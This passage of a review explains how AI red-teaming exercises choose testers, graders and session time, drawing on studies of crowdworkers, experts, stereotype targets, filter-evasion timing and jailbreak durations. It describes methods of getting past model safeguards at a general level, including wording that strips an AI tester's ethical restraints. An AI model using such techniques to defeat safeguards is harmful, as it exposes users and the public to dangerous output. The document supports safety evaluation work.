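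Excluding the worker who made the attack raised the yes-or-no figure further, to 0.55. Attackers seem to judge their own attacks somewhat differently from other raters. This matters for the study's 35% success rate, which is based on the attackers' own ratings.

STAR reports a related statistic, Krippendorff's alpha, of 0.50 on its four-point scale and 0.47 for yes-or-no ratings. Its scales and tasks differ too much from Anthropic's for a close comparison. STAR used matched graders, gave them written rules and asked them for reasons, but they still disagreed often.

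Graders disagreed partly because the rules were unclear. One rule forbade promoting hatred, and graders could not agree on what counts as promoting. When the chatbot wrote a story about two Asian girls who overcome discrimination, one grader reasoned that the story encouraged inclusion and probably broke no rule. Others thought that fiction built on stereotypes did break the rule. Graders also split over dialogues in which the chatbot behaved well at first but gave in later, because some blamed the attacker for tricking it. A clearer rule would remove some of these disagreements, but not those that arise because one grader recognises an allusion and another does not.

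The two kinds of disagreement call for different remedies. If graders differ at random, an organiser can add more of them and average their ratings. But graders can share a blind spot, just as testers can, and then more graders of the same kind will miss the same harms.

High agreement can therefore be misleading. Three graders who know no chemistry might all agree that a worthless drug recipe is dangerous because it looks like a real one. Ganguli and colleagues doubted that their crowdworkers could judge such answers. They suggested that specialist organisations could do the testing in such fields, or that crowdworkers could mark the attacks that need an expert to grade them. The second option is cheap, but it relies on crowdworkers noticing when they don't know enough to judge an answer.

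### Experts who disagree with other experts

Teams that use experts have to decide which kind to recruit. In *A Toolbox for Surfacing Health Equity Harms and Biases*, Pfohl, Cole-Lewis and colleagues (2024) had physicians and health equity experts look for bias in answers from Med-PaLM 2, a medical language model from Google. Health equity is the study of unfair and avoidable differences in health between groups of people.

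Physicians reported bias in 7.8% of their ratings and health equity experts in 22.0% on a set of 240 questions, 140 from existing medical question sets and 100 intended to provoke bias. An organiser who hired only physicians would have found bias about a third as often as one who hired only health equity experts. On a larger collection of provocative questions, however, the two groups reported similar rates, 14.1% for physicians and 12.6% for health equity experts. The gap depended on the questions, so these results don't show that one profession is more sensitive to bias in general.

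Physicians and health equity experts also differed when they compared two models' answers to everyday health questions side by side. Asked which answer was less biased, physicians saw no difference in 96% of cases and health equity experts in 79%. Either the physicians missed real differences or the health equity experts read too much into small ones, and the study's ratings cannot settle which. But the ratings show that "a medical expert graded it" is too vague a description of how an exercise reached its verdicts.

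### Ratings that change with the wording

Graders can also score the same request differently when it is reworded. Ghafouri, Choi and colleagues (2026) examined a dataset in which 100 people rated how harmful requests to a chatbot were, from 0 to 100, in *Position*, a paper about whether human ratings of AI reflect settled opinions. The dataset included three pairs of requests with the same meaning but different wording. In 16.7% of cases, the same person's scores for the two versions were more than 30 points apart. One rater gave 100 to a request for help with overriding a nuclear reactor's safety controls and 0 to a reworded version of it.

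Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic background, ideology and psychological measures explained almost nothing about which raters were inconsistent. If that holds elsewhere, organisers cannot fix the inconsistency by recruiting different kinds of people, and would do better to repeat some items in different words and check which raters contradict themselves.

They also found that the less consistent half of the raters gave scores 13 points lower on average, which they take as a sign that inconsistency makes verdicts more lenient. Removing the most inconsistent raters changed the majority verdict on 18.6% of the requests. Part of the 13-point gap may have a different cause. A person who rates nearly everything close to 100 has little room to be inconsistent, so strict raters will tend to look reliable whether or not they read carefully.

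Three pairs is a very small sample, and the researchers decided that the members of each pair were equivalent. The raters also judged requests, not replies. A reply may give a grader more information, or more wording to be swayed by. On this evidence, the effect is real in one dataset, but its size in red-teaming is unknown.

Results also depend on where an organiser draws the line between success and failure. *What Counts as Attack Success?* (2026) reviewed 76 red-teaming papers and applied eight grading methods to identical outputs. The choice of method and cut-off could change the attack success rate, and in one comparison it changed which model looked more robust. Many of the reviewed papers had taken their criteria from an earlier dataset or grading program without stating them. The first author made all the human judgements in the experiment, and could check technical claims only as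 far as their own knowledge allowed.

### Testers who are the targets of a stereotype

Several of these findings suggest involving the people a stereotype describes. In *Dark and Bright Side of Participatory Red-Teaming with Targets of Stereotyping*, Kim, Lim and colleagues (2026) studied what red-teaming is like for them. They recruited 20 students and graduates of South Korean universities outside the Seoul area. Employers and others often look down on people from these universities, and the common word for them, *jibangdae*, is derogatory. Participants had 45 minutes to make a chatbot, usually ChatGPT, say harmful things about people like themselves.

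The 20 testers made 82 attempts and judged that 52 had succeeded, 16 had failed and 14 were unclear. Many drew on their own lives. A private tutor had heard from older students that parents in one area wanted tutors only from prestigious universities. The tutor therefore asked the chatbot to play a parent who interviews a *jibangdae* graduate and then disparages the candidate to a friend over the phone. Fourteen of the 20 said that 45 minutes was too short. Most had struggled until their first success and improved quickly after it, so a shorter session would have ended just as some of them were starting to improve.

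Participants recognised harm in answers that contained no insult, such as those that described discrimination as a fact of life and advised people to overcome it by themselves. They found answers that argued from statistics harder to judge. Many tried to be objective and graded these answers as safe even though they found them painful. Belonging to the targeted group therefore does not automatically make a grader stricter, and some people may discount the experience for which an organiser recruited them.

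In questionnaires, participants reported much more distress and negative feeling after the session than before it. They also became more conscious of stigma and thought less well of their group, although their self-esteem as individuals did not change significantly. The researchers recommended follow-up support for five of the 20 because of their reactions. One participant said of the chatbot's replies that "it feels like the whole world is speaking to me", since the chatbot had learned from what society had written.

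Some participants were relieved when the chatbot refused to be insulting, and a few found its replies moving. But one participant whose attacks all failed felt ashamed of having repeatedly tried to get a machine to call people like him inferior.

The people who reported pain often also took pride in succeeding, welcomed the chance to talk about a subject they rarely discuss openly, and felt they were protecting later users of the system. One said the replies had saddened her and she was proud of having completed the attack.

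In surveys and informal feedback to Ganguli and colleagues, by contrast, Anthropic's crowdworkers mostly said they enjoyed the task and reported no significant negative emotions. They were free to choose subjects they could tolerate, whereas the Korean participants had to attack their own group. This may well explain the difference, but Kim and colleagues had no comparison group of outsiders doing the same task, so some of the distress might have come from reading 45 minutes of abuse, whoever its target. Their questionnaires also covered only the session, so they do not show how long the effects lasted. Kim and colleagues had turned away seven applicants who showed signs of possible trauma, offered a guided meditation and monitored everyone throughout, so an exercise without those precautions might do more harm.

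Participants were convinced that outsiders could not have asked the same questions, but the study included no outsiders to test this. STAR's results give some reason for caution, since members of a targeted group broke the assigned rule no more often than other testers did. The measured benefit in STAR came from having group members grade the replies. As graders, they don't have to think up insults to themselves, although they still have to read the replies.

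### Lay and expert testers on equal terms

None of this compares lay people with subject experts as testers. A fair comparison would give both groups the same chatbot, task and amount of time, and its graders would not know who made each attack. No such study has come to light, though a few are similar enough to be mistaken for one.

In the workshop behind *Red Teaming Large Language Models for Healthcare*, mixed teams of three to five clinicians and computer scientists attacked the same four models. The teams were mixed so that clinicians could contribute medical knowledge and computer scientists could contribute knowledge of how the models work. This is a sensible way to find failures, but it makes it impossible to tell which group was responsible for what a team found.

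In *CYBERSECEVAL 3* (2024), 62 volunteers at Meta tried hacking challenges with and without help from the company's Llama 3 405B model. Half were experts in attacking computer systems, and the rest had technical backgrounds but no such expertise. With the model's help, the beginners completed 22% more phases of the challenges and the experts 6% fewer, although the model made no significant difference to their success rates. The study measured how much the model helped its users rather than how many of its failures they found.

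The Meta study's result bears on how testers judge severity. A developer who wants to know whether a model would help an attacker may ask experts to try it, as OpenAI did when its weapons testers compared GPT-4 with search engines. But people who already know how to do something have less to gain from help. If the pattern in the study is more than noise, a panel of only experts could report that a model is of little use to attackers when it would be of some use to a beginner.

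Pools have been compared more fairly on grading than on attacking. Pfohl and colleagues had consumers, physicians and health equity experts grade the same set of 240 questions and answers, using the same form. An organiser could also give different pools the same attack task, but experts are expensive, and many of the tasks that would show their advantage take far longer than grading an answer.

*Don't Listen To Me* (2024) comes closest to a direct test of attackers. Self-described experts at getting round a chatbot's safeguards tended to succeed more than self-described novices, but the novices' attempts were more varied. Expertise meant familiarity with ways of fooling chatbots, not knowledge of a subject, so a chemist who had never tried to fool one would have counted as a novice.

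## Experiments on instructions, pay and time

Comparisons of lay and expert attackers usually change the exercise as well as the people. In *On the Framing Effect of AI Red-Teaming Instructions*, their 2026 follow-up to the survey, Feffer and colleagues changed only the instructions, giving the same AI tester 45 different sets.

The research began with a review of how organisers brief testers in 228 exercises and methods, 38 with human testers and 190 with AI testers. The review identified 13 dimensions on which these differ. Some concern the text of the instructions, such as its length, how narrowly it names a risk, and whether it gives examples or defines the harm. Others concern the surrounding exercise, such as who takes part, what they earn and how long they have.

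The review reports time limits from thirty minutes to two weeks. It cites Anthropic's crowd study for the lower figure, but that study describes no time limit.

In the review's lists of human exercises, 21 targeted particular kinds of harm and five were open-ended, so organisers usually choose the harms in advance, as they did with DEF CON's menu.

Pay, time and expertise also tend to change together. Participants in the Korean study of stereotypes received $38 for a short session, while security professionals in another exercise received $2,000 for ten hours' work. The review, like the six exercises in the survey, therefore cannot separate their effects. It also depends on what organisers published. Some withheld their instructions to prevent misuse, and staff at live events may have given explanations that the final report omitted.

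### Instructions for people and for AI testers

An appendix to the review compares instructions written for people with those written for AI testers. Instructions for people usually open with the goal, sometimes suggest topics or strategies, and often set limits on what testers may do. For example, the security professionals were not allowed to carry out destructive actions but could document that they were possible. Instructions for AI testers usually assign a role and often include wording meant to remove the tester's ethical restraints so that it will do the job.

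Organisers more often assign human testers a specific field, such as healthcare, to draw on their knowledge. AI testers more often receive a general request for harmful behaviour. Organisers usually grade human testers' attempts afterwards, whereas many AI testers receive a score after each attempt and use it to choose the next one. Human testers typically have a time limit, set in minutes or days, while AI testers have a limit on the number of attempts.

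These differences make it risky to apply results from AI testers to people. Unlike an AI tester, a person may skim a long briefing because they are paid by the task, or avoid a subject because they find it upsetting.

### An experiment with an AI tester

For the experiment, Feffer and colleagues took five sets of instructions that organisers had written for people, from Anthropic, Meta, the Korean university KAIST, Gray Swan and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI). A language model rewrote each set for three risk domains at three levels of detail, which made 45 versions. The domains were physical harm, psychological harm and harm to autonomy, meaning people's ability to make their own decisions and control their identity and work.

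The same language model then acted as the tester. It wrote 100 attacks for each version and tried them on five openly available models, for a total of 22,500 attempts. Some attempts produced no valid response, which left 20,812 for analysis. A separate AI program scored each reply from 1 to 10, and a score of 6 or more counted as a success.

| How the instructions named the risk | Autonomy | Physical | Psychological | All three |
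|---|---|---|---|---|
| The broad domain only | 19.2% | 14.6% | 20.7% | 18.3% |
| A narrower kind of harm | 18.9% | 13.1% | 16.0% | 16.1% |
| A narrower kind of harm and one specific case | 15.3% | 12.5% | 22.7% | 17.3% |

A moderate amount of detail worked worst only for psychological harm. In the other two domains, the success rate fell each time the instructions became more specific. An organiser therefore cannot take a general rule about the right level of detail from the combined figures in the last column, although they seem to show that a moderate amount works worst.

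The tester succeeded in 21.7% of attempts when the original instructions included examples and 14.4% when they did not. The success rate was 15.1% when the instructions included definitions of harm and 18.7% when they did not. It was 18.0% for short instructions, 14.9% for medium-length ones and 19.2% for long ones.

Feffer and colleagues also estimated how much the risk domain and the target model each affected the odds of success (the chance of success divided by the chance of failure). A typical shift between risk domains changed the odds by a factor of about 1.24, and a typical shift between target models by about 1.31. These shifts would raise a success rate of 17% to about 20% and 21%, respectively. The researchers conclude that the choice of risk domain matters nearly as much as the choice of target model.

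That comparison covers only three risk domains and five target models, three from Mistral and two from the GLM family. A more varied set might have made the choice of model look more important.

The researchers found the same main patterns when they repeated the experiment with a more capable commercial model. This model succeeded more often as the attacker and resisted more often as the target.

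### How much the instructions explain

The results for examples and definitions are the ones an organiser would most like to use, but they are among the least reliable. The researchers controlled the risk domain and the level of detail, but whether a set of instructions had examples or definitions depended on the original. Anthropic's instructions had examples but no definitions, Meta's had definitions but no examples, AISI's had both, and the other two sets had neither.

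If the usable attempts were spread evenly, the published averages imply that versions based on Anthropic's instructions succeeded about 13 percentage points more often than versions based on Meta's. Anthropic had asked for a wide range of bad behaviour, while Meta had asked for offensive language, told testers to avoid swearing at the chatbot and limited messages to 30 words. Any of these differences could have affected the attacks, and repeating the experiment with another model does not remove them.

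The labels may also be inaccurate. Feffer and colleagues recorded whether the original instructions contained examples or definitions and assumed that rewriting did not change this. But they gave the rewriting model a definition of the risk every time, and a specific example at the highest level of detail. Some versions labelled as lacking a definition may therefore have contained one.

The 20,812 attempts also make the experiment look larger than it was, because the researchers used only 45 versions of the instructions, and attacks written from the same version are likely to resemble one another. Their statistical model accounts for similarities within a risk domain, an original source or a target model, but not within each version of the instructions. The results are therefore probably less certain than the reported significance tests indicate, especially the result for definitions, which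 was only just significant.

The features of the instructions explained about 6% of the variation in outcomes. Adding differences between domains, sources and target models raised this to about 10%. Knowing the instructions would therefore not help much in predicting whether a particular attack will work. Such an effect can still be useful, because an organiser making thousands of attempts would notice a rise from 14% to 22%.

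The experiment measured how often testers succeeded at producing the kinds of harm they were assigned, not the range of harms they found. The researchers' claim that instructions limit which harms an exercise can reveal follows from how testing works, and would be true whatever the success rates had been.

The study is best treated as a source of ideas to try with human testers. Feffer and colleagues say that simulations cannot replace research with people. One of their explanations for the lower success rate with definitions is that a formal definition may trigger a safety refusal in an AI tester, which is less likely with a person. They also kept expertise and resource limits fixed, and pay did not apply to an AI tester. The experiment therefore cannot show whether crowds find easy failures because they are rushed, badly paid or short of knowledge.

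### Feedback and pay for human writers

In an older experiment, *What Ingredients Make for an Effective Crowdsourcing Protocol* (Nangia, Sugawara and colleagues, 2021) randomly assigned Mechanical Turk workers to four ways of organising a writing task. The workers read a passage and wrote multiple-choice questions that people could answer but that might catch out someone who had not read carefully. The researchers tested the questions on language models of the time. Writing hard questions partly resembles red-teaming, since both require a person to find what a model gets wrong, but these workers were not attacking a model or trying to produce anything harmful.

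The first group only wrote questions, and the second also had to explain what made each question difficult. The other two groups took a tutorial and went through several rounds in which they received feedback and the weakest writers dropped out. Experts gave the feedback in one of these groups. In the other, experts graded the first round and fellow crowdworkers then took over.

Expert feedback produced the hardest questions. On questions where all the human checkers agreed, people outscored one model, RoBERTa, by 13.9 percentage points in the expert feedback group, 9.7 in the crowd feedback group and 7.0 in the group that simply wrote questions. On a second model, the gap for crowd feedback was smaller than for the group with no feedback. In the crowd feedback group, the largest gain in difficulty followed the one round that experts had graded.

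One likely reason is that crowdworkers often disagreed about which questions were good. Krippendorff's alpha, which is 1 for perfect agreement, was 0.65 among the experts and 0.33 among the crowdworkers. Writers can learn little from inconsistent comments. Crowd feedback was also the most expensive option, at $5 per finished question, compared with $4.23 for expert feedback, including the experts' time, and $1.75 for no feedback.

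Asking workers for explanations didn't help. About 48% of the explanations in a sample were copies or near copies of others, and most of those would have fitted any question. Anthropic's crowdworkers saved effort in a similar way by using templates. Nangia and colleagues aimed to pay at least $15 an hour, but decent pay does not stop people from cutting corners on a part of the task that nobody checks.

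The study cannot show how much pay matters, because the researchers never varied it on its own. All four groups had similar hourly rates, but workers in the two feedback groups also earned bonuses of $5, $7 and $10 for getting through successive rounds. The study also does not separate the effect of teaching from that of selection. Only about a fifth of those who finished the tutorial reached the last round, so the final questions may have been harder because the feedback improved the writers, because the weaker writers had left, or both.

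Harder questions were not necessarily more varied. About 15% of questions from the expert feedback group would suit any passage, such as asking which statement is true, compared with 3% from the group with no feedback. Feedback that rewards success could also lead red-teamers to repeat a reliable formula.

### Minutes per successful attack

Ziegler, Nix and colleagues (2022), at the AI safety organisation Redwood Research, measured testers' time directly in *Adversarial Training for High-Stakes Reliability*. They built a filter designed to block any sentence in which someone got hurt when a language model continued a story. Contractors tried to write injuries that the filter would miss, and the researchers used the successful attempts to train a stronger one.

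After the training that strengthened the filter, contractors took about twice as long to get an injury past it. The average time rose from 20 to 44 minutes without software that suggested changes to the text, and from 13 to 26 minutes with it.

In the main experiment, the researchers randomly assigned each contractor a version of the filter each day without saying which. Contractors clocked in and out, and the system stopped the clock after five minutes of inactivity. Other contractors then checked that each successful passage contained an injury.

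The improvement did not show up on ordinary passages, those nobody had written to fool the filter. On these, the original and strengthened filters each missed 2 of 2,447 injuries. Recording only whether the contractors could defeat each filter would not have shown a difference either, since they defeated both.

A short session would have given only a hint of the difference between the two filters. If contractors find failures at a steady rate, as in the simple search model, a contractor has a 92% chance of finding at least one in 50 minutes against the original filter and a 68% chance against the stronger one. After a full working day, almost every contractor would have found a failure in both.

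The averages are a weaker guide to how serious the failures were. Against the stronger filter, contractors tended to find borderline cases, such as a hint that a character had died some time earlier. The graders also had no "unsure" option because of a misunderstanding with a supplier, so some doubtful passages counted as successes. Finding a clear and serious injury would presumably have taken longer.

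One of the researchers did find an example in which a character unmistakably dies, after about an hour of attempts with the same software. Ziegler and colleagues attribute such differences partly to the researchers' ways of searching, and say that the examples people find depend greatly on who is looking. This fits the idea that people who know a system well find failures that contractors miss, but it is a single case and not a measured comparison of the two groups.

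### Time to a first failure

Redwood's figures are averages over many successes by the same people. For a chatbot with strong safeguards, an organiser may care more about how long a skilled tester takes to get the first success. The two measures are the same, on average, if the tester succeeds at a steady rate, but the first success takes longer than the average if it requires hours of preparation and later ones reuse the same idea.

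AISI's *Frontier AI Trends Report*, published in December 2025, shows why the time is worth recording. In every system they tested, AISI's experts found a universal jailbreak, which is a technique that gets round a system's safeguards across a range of harmful requests. A yes-or-no result would therefore have been the same for every system. But for requests about biological misuse, the experts needed 40 times as long with one model as with another released six months earlier. The British government's announcement, *Inaugural report pioneered by AI Security Institute gives clearest picture yet*, describes this as an increase from minutes to several hours.

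The increase applies only to certain models and kinds of request. In *State of Jailbreaks*, a talk published by the research organisation FAR.AI, the speaker says that some requests still take the team about ten minutes, because companies have concentrated on protecting models against some kinds of misuse. The time also varied between companies' latest models, from about 30 minutes for some to about five hours for others. The fact that a model takes a long time to fail on biological misuse is therefore no reason to expect good protection against other harms.

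Recording time also lets an organiser use the results of testers who found nothing. Suppose five people may each spend up to ten hours on a system. Three find a failure, after two, five and eight hours, and the other two stop at ten hours without finding one. Averaging only the three successful times gives five hours, which makes the system look weaker than it is. Counting everyone's time gives 35 hours of searching for three failures, or an estimate of nearly 12 hours per failure if testers find failures at a steady rate.

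If testers find no failures, the number of hours they spent still puts an upper limit on how common failures are likely to be for them. A team that would normally find one failure every ten hours has only a 5% chance of finding none in 30 hours, so finding none in that time is fairly good evidence that the team's rate is lower. A report of "no failure found" that omits the hours is weaker evidence, because the testers may have spent only an afternoon.

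Hours are hard to count when testers work at home. *Constitutional Classifiers* (2025) describes a contest in which Anthropic invited 405 people to attack a new set of safeguards. The paper estimates from usage records and a survey that they spent 4,720 hours, with a 90% confidence interval of 3,242 to 7,417. The researchers paid $50 for each survey response and told participants that the payment did not depend on the hours they reported, which removed one reason to exaggerate. Counting errors this large could partly explain a doubling of the time to failure, but could not plausibly explain a 40-fold increase.

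The time testers need to break a system also depends on what counts as a successful attack. In the follow-up, *Constitutional Classifiers++* (2026), testers reported how long they had spent developing each attempt. An attempt succeeded if the reply earned at least half the score of a reply from a model without safeguards. With a threshold of three quarters, testers would probably have needed longer.

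A time to first failure, like a success rate, is hard to interpret without knowing the test conditions. It can also go out of date quickly, because if an expert who needed several hours publishes the method, the next person may need only a few minutes.

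## How to choose testers, graders and time

No published study seems to have compared lay and expert attackers on equal terms, so an organiser has to choose a team on weaker evidence. An organiser can make most of the choice by asking two questions about each risk area. The first is whether a lay person can produce the failure within minutes, which suggests who should attack and for how long. The second is whether a lay person can recognise the failure, which suggests who should grade. The table shows the four combinations. It combines evidence on crowds, expert teams and graders, but no experiment has tested it as a rule.

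| | A lay person can recognise the failure | Recognising it takes an expert |
|---|---|---|
| A lay person can produce it in minutes | Lay testers and lay graders. Example: a recipe with walnuts for someone who has a nut allergy | Lay testers and expert graders. Example: bad advice about combining medicines |
| Producing it takes hours or unusual skill | Patient, skilled testers and lay graders. Example: a forbidden picture from a well-guarded image generator | Experts in both roles. Example: working instructions for a chemical weapon |

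The walnut recipe resembles a task in a pilot evaluation by NIST (2025), in which red-teamers tried to make a meal-planning chatbot suggest ingredients the user had ruled out. Anyone who has read the request can see that the recipe shouldn't include walnuts. For a task like this, the organiser gains most from recruiting many people with different diets, and each needs only a short session.

The same chatbot can also fail in ways that lay graders would miss. One of the pilot's fixed prompts asked for hamburgers and hot dogs for a patient with coeliac disease, who must avoid gluten. Most soy sauce contains wheat, so a marinade made with it would be a mistake, but many people would not notice. The organiser therefore has to ask the two questions separately for each kind of failure.

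Bad medical advice is often easy to get by accident. A man who takes warfarin, which prevents blood clots, might ask a chatbot whether he can take ibuprofen for a sore knee. If it says yes, he may accept the answer without realizing that the combination raises his risk of serious bleeding. Patients make good testers here because, like real users, they leave out details that a doctor would think to include. But a clinician has to read the conversations, including those the testers thought were fine. At DEF CON in 2023, graders saw only what players chose to submit. Graders working that way would miss the warfarin answer, because a tester who thought it was fine would not submit it.

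When testers work from a list of prohibited images, it is usually obvious whether a picture matches a description on the list. Ofcom's *Red Teaming for GenAI Harms* (2024), a discussion paper from the UK's online safety regulator, describes how Snap, the company behind Snapchat, offered hackers a reward for each weakness they found in its AI features and gave them a list of about a hundred images that its rules prohibited. A member of Snap's safety team was surprised that many of the hackers knew little about AI and got past the filters through creativity and persistence. For this kind of work, an organiser should recruit people on their record of finding weaknesses, give them days instead of minutes, and pay more for the harder items on the list.

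Testing a model for weapons instructions takes experts both to write the prompts and to grade the answers, and few people qualify. A chemist may also have no practice in fooling chatbots, so it makes sense to pair her with someone who has and to have a second chemist grade the results. Secrecy further limits who can take part. OpenAI's *Advancing red teaming with people and AI* (2024) warns that testing can itself produce dangerous information, such as a new way around a model's safeguards, and calls for strict control over who sees it. The company also expects people to need more knowledge to judge the answers as models improve. If so, more kinds of failure will need expert graders.

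Experts are scarce, so their time is best used on failures that other people can't find. NIST's risk management profile for generative AI suggests saving experts' time by having them correct or verify prompts written by members of the public.

### Checking the answers with a small trial

An organiser can easily misjudge who should test and grade and how long sessions should last, so it helps to run a small pilot first. Ten lay testers get half an hour each, then both lay graders and an expert read everything they produced. If the expert finds failures that the lay graders missed, the full exercise needs expert grading. If most testers succeed only in the last few minutes, the sessions are too short. If nobody succeeds, the system may be safe or the task may be too hard for lay testers, so the organiser should have a few skilled people try for a day before deciding.

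Asking the testers is less reliable. In its 2025 pilot, NIST gave red-teamers a questionnaire with questions close to the two in the table. It asked how much effort it took to make the chatbot misbehave and whether it was obvious when it had. But a tester who overlooked a failure cannot report that it was hard to see. Even the pilot's annotators, who graded the conversations afterwards, were often unsure. In one set of 741 judgements on whether a chatbot had broken its rules, they answered 111 times that they could not tell.

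The answers also go out of date as companies strengthen their filters and hackers publish new methods, so the organiser should repeat the trial after each major change to the system.

### Who would be harmed

A third question is who would be harmed. The answer helps decide when people from a particular group should take part. A stolen password can hurt almost anyone in much the same way, so participants' group membership matters little. It matters more when a failure would hurt only some people, or when people disagree about whether it is harmful.

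People who test for hate speech may need to know the phrases a particular group uses, as well as the language. Ofcom describes how ActiveFence, an online safety company, tested several language models with native speakers of seven languages. To test for hate speech in Bengali, the testers wrote prompts with the anti-Hindu phrases that Muslim nationalists in Bangladesh use. A Hindu from Bangladesh would probably know those phrases, but a fluent speaker from elsewhere might not.

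In STAR, members of a targeted group recognised more hate speech than outsiders did but were no better at producing it, so an organiser should ask them to grade first and to attack only if they want to. They can also help decide which harms to test for before testing begins. NIST recommends talking directly to communities that a system might affect to find out who could be hurt. Some of these people will never use the system, so an organiser who recruits only from its customers will miss them. For example, a tenant can lose a flat because a landlord's chatbot misjudged her application.

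### Protecting the testers

The Korean students who attacked a stereotype about themselves reported much more distress afterwards. Specialists who read violent or sexual material for weeks face a different strain. NIST advises organisers to obtain informed consent, pay participants and let them withdraw from both the exercise and later use of their data. The option to withdraw data matters when testers have drawn on their own illnesses or experiences of abuse.

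The way the work is organized can also protect testers and graders. One person interviewed by Ofcom said red-teamers often reach a saturation point after about 20 hours of reviewing content. This one opinion doesn't establish a safe limit, but it is a reason to spread grading over more people, since tired graders also miss more. Snap and its partner HackerOne blurred explicit images until the tester chose to view them. Anthropic set up online spaces where its testers could talk to one another.

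Letting testers refuse a subject protects them but can leave gaps in coverage, as may have happened with child abuse and self-harm in Anthropic's crowd study. Organisers can let testers refuse and still cover these subjects by recruiting extra people who already work with such material and paying them for time spent on breaks and support. Paying for each failure found is a poor choice here because anyone who stops loses pay.

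Some tests are illegal even if the testers consent. In the UK it is a crime to make or possess sexual images of children, so companies cannot test directly whether a model will produce them. According to Ofcom, the child safety organisation Thorn suggests testing separately whether the model can make pornography and whether it can depict children. A model that can do both can probably produce sexual images of children.

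### Dividing 200 hours on a health chatbot

Suppose a company has 200 paid hours to test a chatbot that answers health questions. Many of the failures it should worry about are easy to produce but hard for a patient to recognise, so patients do the largest share of the testing and clinicians grade the results. The split below is one reasonable way to divide the hours.

| Testers | What they do | What their share can reveal | What it cannot reveal |
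|---|---|---|---|
| Patients and carers, 80 hours | 80 people spend an hour each asking about their own situations | Bad answers to the questions people really ask | Rare failures, and those that take long preparation |
| Clinicians, 70 hours | Seven people from different specialties spend ten hours each on difficult cases | Dangerous answers in cases that a patient would not think to describe | How patients phrase their questions, and risks outside the seven specialties |
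| Open exploration, 50 hours | Five people from varied backgrounds spend ten hours each without a list of risks | Kinds of harm that the company had not considered | How common any of these harms are |

The patients would produce about 400 conversations at STAR's pace of 12 minutes each. If one conversation in 200 contains a dangerous answer, they have an 87% chance of producing at least one. If the rate is one in 10,000, the chance is only 4%, yet a chatbot that holds a million conversations would still give about 100 dangerous answers. The patients' share is therefore good for finding common failures but provides little evidence about rare ones.

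Someone also has to read the 400 conversations. If two clinicians each spend six minutes on every one, grading adds 80 hours to the 200. Ofcom cites a report that OpenAI paid its GPT-4 experts about $100 an hour. At that rate, the clinicians' testing and grading would cost $15,000. A company that cannot afford this should cut the clinicians' attacking time before their grading time, because it will learn little about medical safety from the patients' conversations until a qualified person has read them.

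The patients' own ratings are still worth collecting. In the 2025 NIST pilot, ordinary users also tried the meal planner, and the pilot turned each group's answers into a risk score out of 10. The meal planner scored 3.56 from the annotators and 2.03 from the users. A chatbot that was supposed to avoid spoiling television plots scored 3.58 from the annotators and 5.00 from the users. The two groups answered different questions, so the gaps do not show which was right. But if a company had asked only one group, its view of each product's risk would have depended on which group it asked.

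In the search model, the expert had an 88% chance of finding a failure in ten hours. If the same holds for each clinician and all seven specialties contain failures, the chance that every clinician finds one is about 40%, so at least one specialty will probably look safe when it is not. Assigning two clinicians to a specialty would cut the chance of missing its failures from 12% to about 1.5%, but the same hours would cover only half as many specialties.

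The five explorers might include a medical interpreter, someone who cares for a parent with dementia and a successful contest hacker. The interpreter might discover that the chatbot leaves out a warning when it answers in Portuguese, a problem that would not appear on a list arranged by disease. An open brief is not enough by itself, since most participants at DEF CON in 2024 had one and still tried to get past the safeguards. The company could ask each explorer to propose at least five different harms and spend no more than two hours on each. It should schedule this work first so that the patients and clinicians can follow up on the explorers' findings.

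The 200 hours of testing would miss some failures. For example, a person who asks the chatbot about her weight every day for six months may be harmed by its answers taken together, even if each one looks acceptable. To find such harm, the company would have to follow volunteers over time or, with users' consent, study real conversations.

### What published guidance recommends

Official and industry guidance mostly favours mixed teams. NIST's generative AI profile describes four arrangements: the general public, experts, a combination of the two, and people working with AI. It adds that public exercises can work better with large groups. Ofcom advises companies to combine technical and subject knowledge and to recruit people who reflect different groups in society. OpenAI chooses outside testers to match its priorities for a system, looking for knowledge of a science, a region's politics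 or a language. The 2024 survey by Feffer and colleagues includes questions for organisers about whom they included and excluded, how many came from outside the company, and what blind spots the group may have, but it does not prescribe a team.

The guidance differs on how independent the process should be. At OpenAI, internal staff set the first testing priorities from what they know about the model, and outside testers later refine or expand them. This is efficient because the staff know what has changed since the last version. But testing then starts from the company's own list, so a narrow selection of experts can limit the findings. *Ask What Your Country Can Do For You* reports a similar criticism, that in-house testing favours developers' categories of harm over those that users might name. NIST recommends checking that the people who carry out a feedback exercise are not also developing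 the same model. This prevents one conflict of interest, but the company can still set the first priorities.

Companies also decide whether outsiders can test their systems. Ofcom notes that some developers prohibit independent red-teaming and may suspend the accounts of people who try it. Feffer and colleagues asked several companies for permission to attack their closed models in a 2026 experiment, but received no reply and left those models out. Experts who need a company's invitation to test may hesitate to publish findings that would keep them from being invited again.

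Organisers have little guidance on how to divide the hours. Ofcom says resources should match the risk, with larger teams for models that have more features and users. One question in the question bank is whether testers' resources realistically match those of an attacker. This is a good test for security but a poor one for bad medical advice, which involves no attacker. Neither source covers when lay graders are good enough.

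Critics say public red-teaming exercises serve publicity more than safety. Feffer and colleagues argued more broadly in 2024 that public talk of red-teaming does more to reassure regulators than to offer a concrete solution. The Knight First Amendment Institute's *Experimental Publics* finds that many developers cautiously accept public feedback as necessary for their systems to work well but keep the main decisions with technical experts.

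The complaint is fair when a company chooses the risks, announces how many people came and promises nothing about the results. It is weaker when the findings change something, as when the Allen Institute added a warning to its documentation after DEF CON in 2024. An organiser can help outsiders tell the two cases apart by publishing, before the event, who will respond to the findings and by what date. The company also has to be willing to act on bad findings. Experts told Ofcom that some firms fail to do this because they are eager to release a product, and Ofcom advises firms to keep open the option of cancelling it.

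### What automated testing leaves to people

Software can now produce far more attacks than people could write. To estimate costs, Ofcom imagined a social media company testing a chatbot for content that promotes eating disorders. The team writes some prompts by hand, and a language model turns them into 10,000 variations. The exercise still takes 143 person-days, including 55 to run the attacks. The specialist in eating disorders and child safety works for 33 days, all on planning, scenarios, analysis and the report.

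In their 2026 experiment, Feffer and colleagues left both the attacks and the grading to AI, but people still chose which harms to test. The researchers also read some of the output, including accounts of murder, abuse and self-harm. Automation can therefore reduce the number of people who see disturbing material, but those who check the results still see some of it.

Automated red-teaming helps most with failures that take persistence to produce and are easy to recognise. A program can try thousands of ways to extract a password overnight, and a simple check can confirm whether one worked. Producing varied attacks is harder. OpenAI reported in 2024 that automated attackers often repeated known strategies or produced new ones that failed. Its researchers had one model propose goals for the attacks and trained a second to pursue them, with extra reward for attacks unlike earlier ones. This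 produced more varied attacks, but rewarding difference does not direct the software towards the harms that would matter to a patient or a tenant.

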